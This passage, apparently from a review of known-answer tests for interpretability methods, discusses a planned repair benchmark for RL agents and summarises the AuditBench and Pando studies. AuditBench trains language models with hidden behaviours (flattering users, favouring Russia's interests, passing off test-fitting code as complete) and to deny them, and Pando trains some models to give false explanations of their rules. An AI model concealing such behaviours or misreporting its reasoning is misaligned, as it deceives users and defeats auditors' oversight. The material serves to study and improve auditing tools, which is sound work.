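limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the broken agent scores 20, an agent without the malfunction scores 100, and the repaired agent scores 60. The repair score is 0.5.

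Every malfunction also has two controls. In the first, the language model has only the code and the agent, with no explanation method. If it reaches a repair score of 0.4 that way, the method in the example adds only 0.1. In the second, called a cheat oracle, the model gets a plain description of the malfunction. This shows roughly how much any explanation could help, since the model may fail to fix a malfunction even when told what it is. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs per combination of method and malfunction, and predict that in some combinations the explanation will make the repair worse.

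One planned malfunction makes an agent short-sighted. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. Its discount factor, the number by which it multiplies a future reward for each step of delay, is 0.3 instead of the usual 0.99. A large treasure five steps away is then worth 10 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.02, while a small one a single step away is worth 0.3, so the agent will tend to take nearby small treasures.

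A successful repair would show that the explanation was useful, but would be only indirect evidence that it was faithful. Suppose an explanation wrongly attributes the fault to the agent's view of the grid. The language model might open the settings file to check this, notice the discount factor and fix it. A faithful saliency map, on the other hand, might highlight the small treasure next to the agent, which wouldn't help the model find the fault. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method might raise the repair score by "short-circuiting understanding". Subtracting the score of the control without explanations accounts for the language model's own debugging skill, but doesn't show whether the explanation gave the model true information or just happened to lead it to the right file.

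A placebo control like the one proposed for user studies would narrow this gap. The language model would get an explanation that the same method produced for an agent with a different malfunction.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

The largest known-answer tests so far have been run on language models. They follow the same logic as tests on policies that play games or control robots, but many of the tools are different, so the results may not carry over to those policies.

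Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of a large language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some favor Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some present programs that only pass the given test cases as complete solutions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. A second language model, the investigator, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Some of the results were:

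| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The first row is needed to interpret the 22.3% success rate, because it shows that the investigator did better without the tool. Changing the activations often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. The best tools only varied the model's input text, though tools that read or altered its internal activity helped with some models.

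*AuditBench* also shows that a selection rule can favour a tool whose output its user can't interpret, even when the rule uses the right answer. Running a full investigation for every version of a tool would have been too slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the models with a quicker check, which judged whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check did not always help the investigator. For the model that writes programs to fit the test cases, one tool correctly picked out internal features related to programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

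The investigators had to discover what a model does, which is easier than discovering which factors produce a given output.

### Hidden rules in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted the factors by training 720 small language models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a decision tree. Each question lists ten fields, such as color and horsepower, and each model's tree uses one to four of them. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95% of validation cases.

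The investigator, a language model, sees ten questions with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same questions. It writes down the rule it infers, and a second language model applies that rule to 90 new questions. The two scores are the accuracy of these predictions and the F1 of the fields in the inferred rule. The table shows results for models not trained to explain themselves.

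| Information besides the ten answers | Accuracy, all rules | F1, all rules | Accuracy, four-field rules | F1, four-field rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% | 57.2% | 34.0% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% | 58.6% | 48.3% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% | 57.2% | 37.3% |
| None (copies the answer to the most similar question) | 65.1% | – | 59.0% | – |

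Relevance patching refines the gradient method. The logit lens converts the network's intermediate activity into words, and circuit tracing follows chains of internal features to the output. Only the two gradient-based tools reliably do better than using no tool.

Held-out accuracy hides much of the difference between the tools. For four-field rules, copying the answer to the most similar question was right 59.0% of the time, within the margin of error of the best tool, although copying names no fields. The F1 scores differ far more. Some of the gain on four-field rules could come from naming more fields, because an investigator that named all ten would score 57%. But naming all ten would score only 33% on two-field rules, where relevance patching raised F1 from 75.5% to 90.2%, so it must have helped identify the right fields.

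Zhong and colleagues also examined why the logit lens failed. In the car-buying models, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's importance scores depended on whether a field was in the planted rule. This accounted for about 56% of the variation for relevance patching but about 2% for the logit lens, where 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens tended to give a field a similar score whether or not the model used it, much as a saliency map can highlight whatever stands out on the screen.

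In other versions of the experiment, the researchers trained the models to explain their answers with either the true rule or a false one that used entirely different fields. Investigators who read the true explanations predicted 81.8% of answers correctly, compared with 73.0% without them. False explanations lowered accuracy slightly, from 75.0% to 73.1%. This setup resembles the placebo design for user studies, with a language model as the reader.

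Finally, a coding agent worked for about 25 hours to improve the investigator, using only the car-buying models. It tried 78 variants. The best raised F1 from 80.1% to 85.0% on those models and from 77.5% to 80.5% on models with other kinds of question. The smaller gain is a more realistic estimate of what the tuning achieved. Researchers could likewise tune an explanation method's settings on one set of planted policies and test them on policies from a different game.

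### Are planted reasons too easy to find?

The main objection to known-answer tests is that planted reasons may differ from those a policy learns by itself. A planted rule has a few clear, named factors, while a policy that learns from millions of frames may combine dozens of weak cues, many of which have no name. The network may also store planted reasons differently. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, which may make the behaviour easier to find.

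Their results show that the planting method matters a great deal. Some models learned a behaviour by reading documents that described it, and others by imitating conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination of planting method and training against confessing, and 22.2% with the hardest. Testing only on the easiest models would have badly overestimated the tools' effectiveness.

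Zhong and colleagues reply that a simplified test is still informative when methods fail it. If a method can't find one of ten labelled fields in a small model, it is unlikely to find a subtler reason in a larger one. This is a good argument about failures. People trust an explanation method because they assume it finds the reasons behind a policy's actions, and failing a simple known case undermines that assumption. Anyone who still wants to use the method then needs to show a known case in which it works.

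The reply assumes that the planted case is easier for the method, which isn't always true. Some of the tools in *Pando* rely on a catalogue of internal features that other researchers compiled from the original model before the rule was planted, so the catalogue may have no entry for the new rule. Similarly, a saliency method with a wide blur might miss a hint a few pixels across but work well on villagers and skeletons. Before concluding that a method has failed, researchers should check that the planting didn't put it at a special disadvantage.

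Success is harder to generalize from than failure, because a method that finds a bright hint at the top of the screen may still miss less obvious reasons. Researchers can make success more informative by planting reasons in several ways. They can write the rule directly, hide part of the input (as with the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship), or arrange the training levels so that a misleading cue always accompanies the reward, as in CoinRun. In the last case the reason comes from ordinary training, so it should resemble a natural one more closely. But researchers are then less certain of the answer, because they have to find out by intervention which cue the agent learned.

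Researchers can also make the planted reasons gradually harder. In *Pando*, relevance patching had an F1 of 98.6% for rules with one field, 90.2% with two, 67.9% with three and 56.7% with four. A series of scores is more useful than a single pass or fail because it gives some idea of where the method stops working. These scores give little reason to trust the method's list of causes for a policy that might depend on twenty fields.
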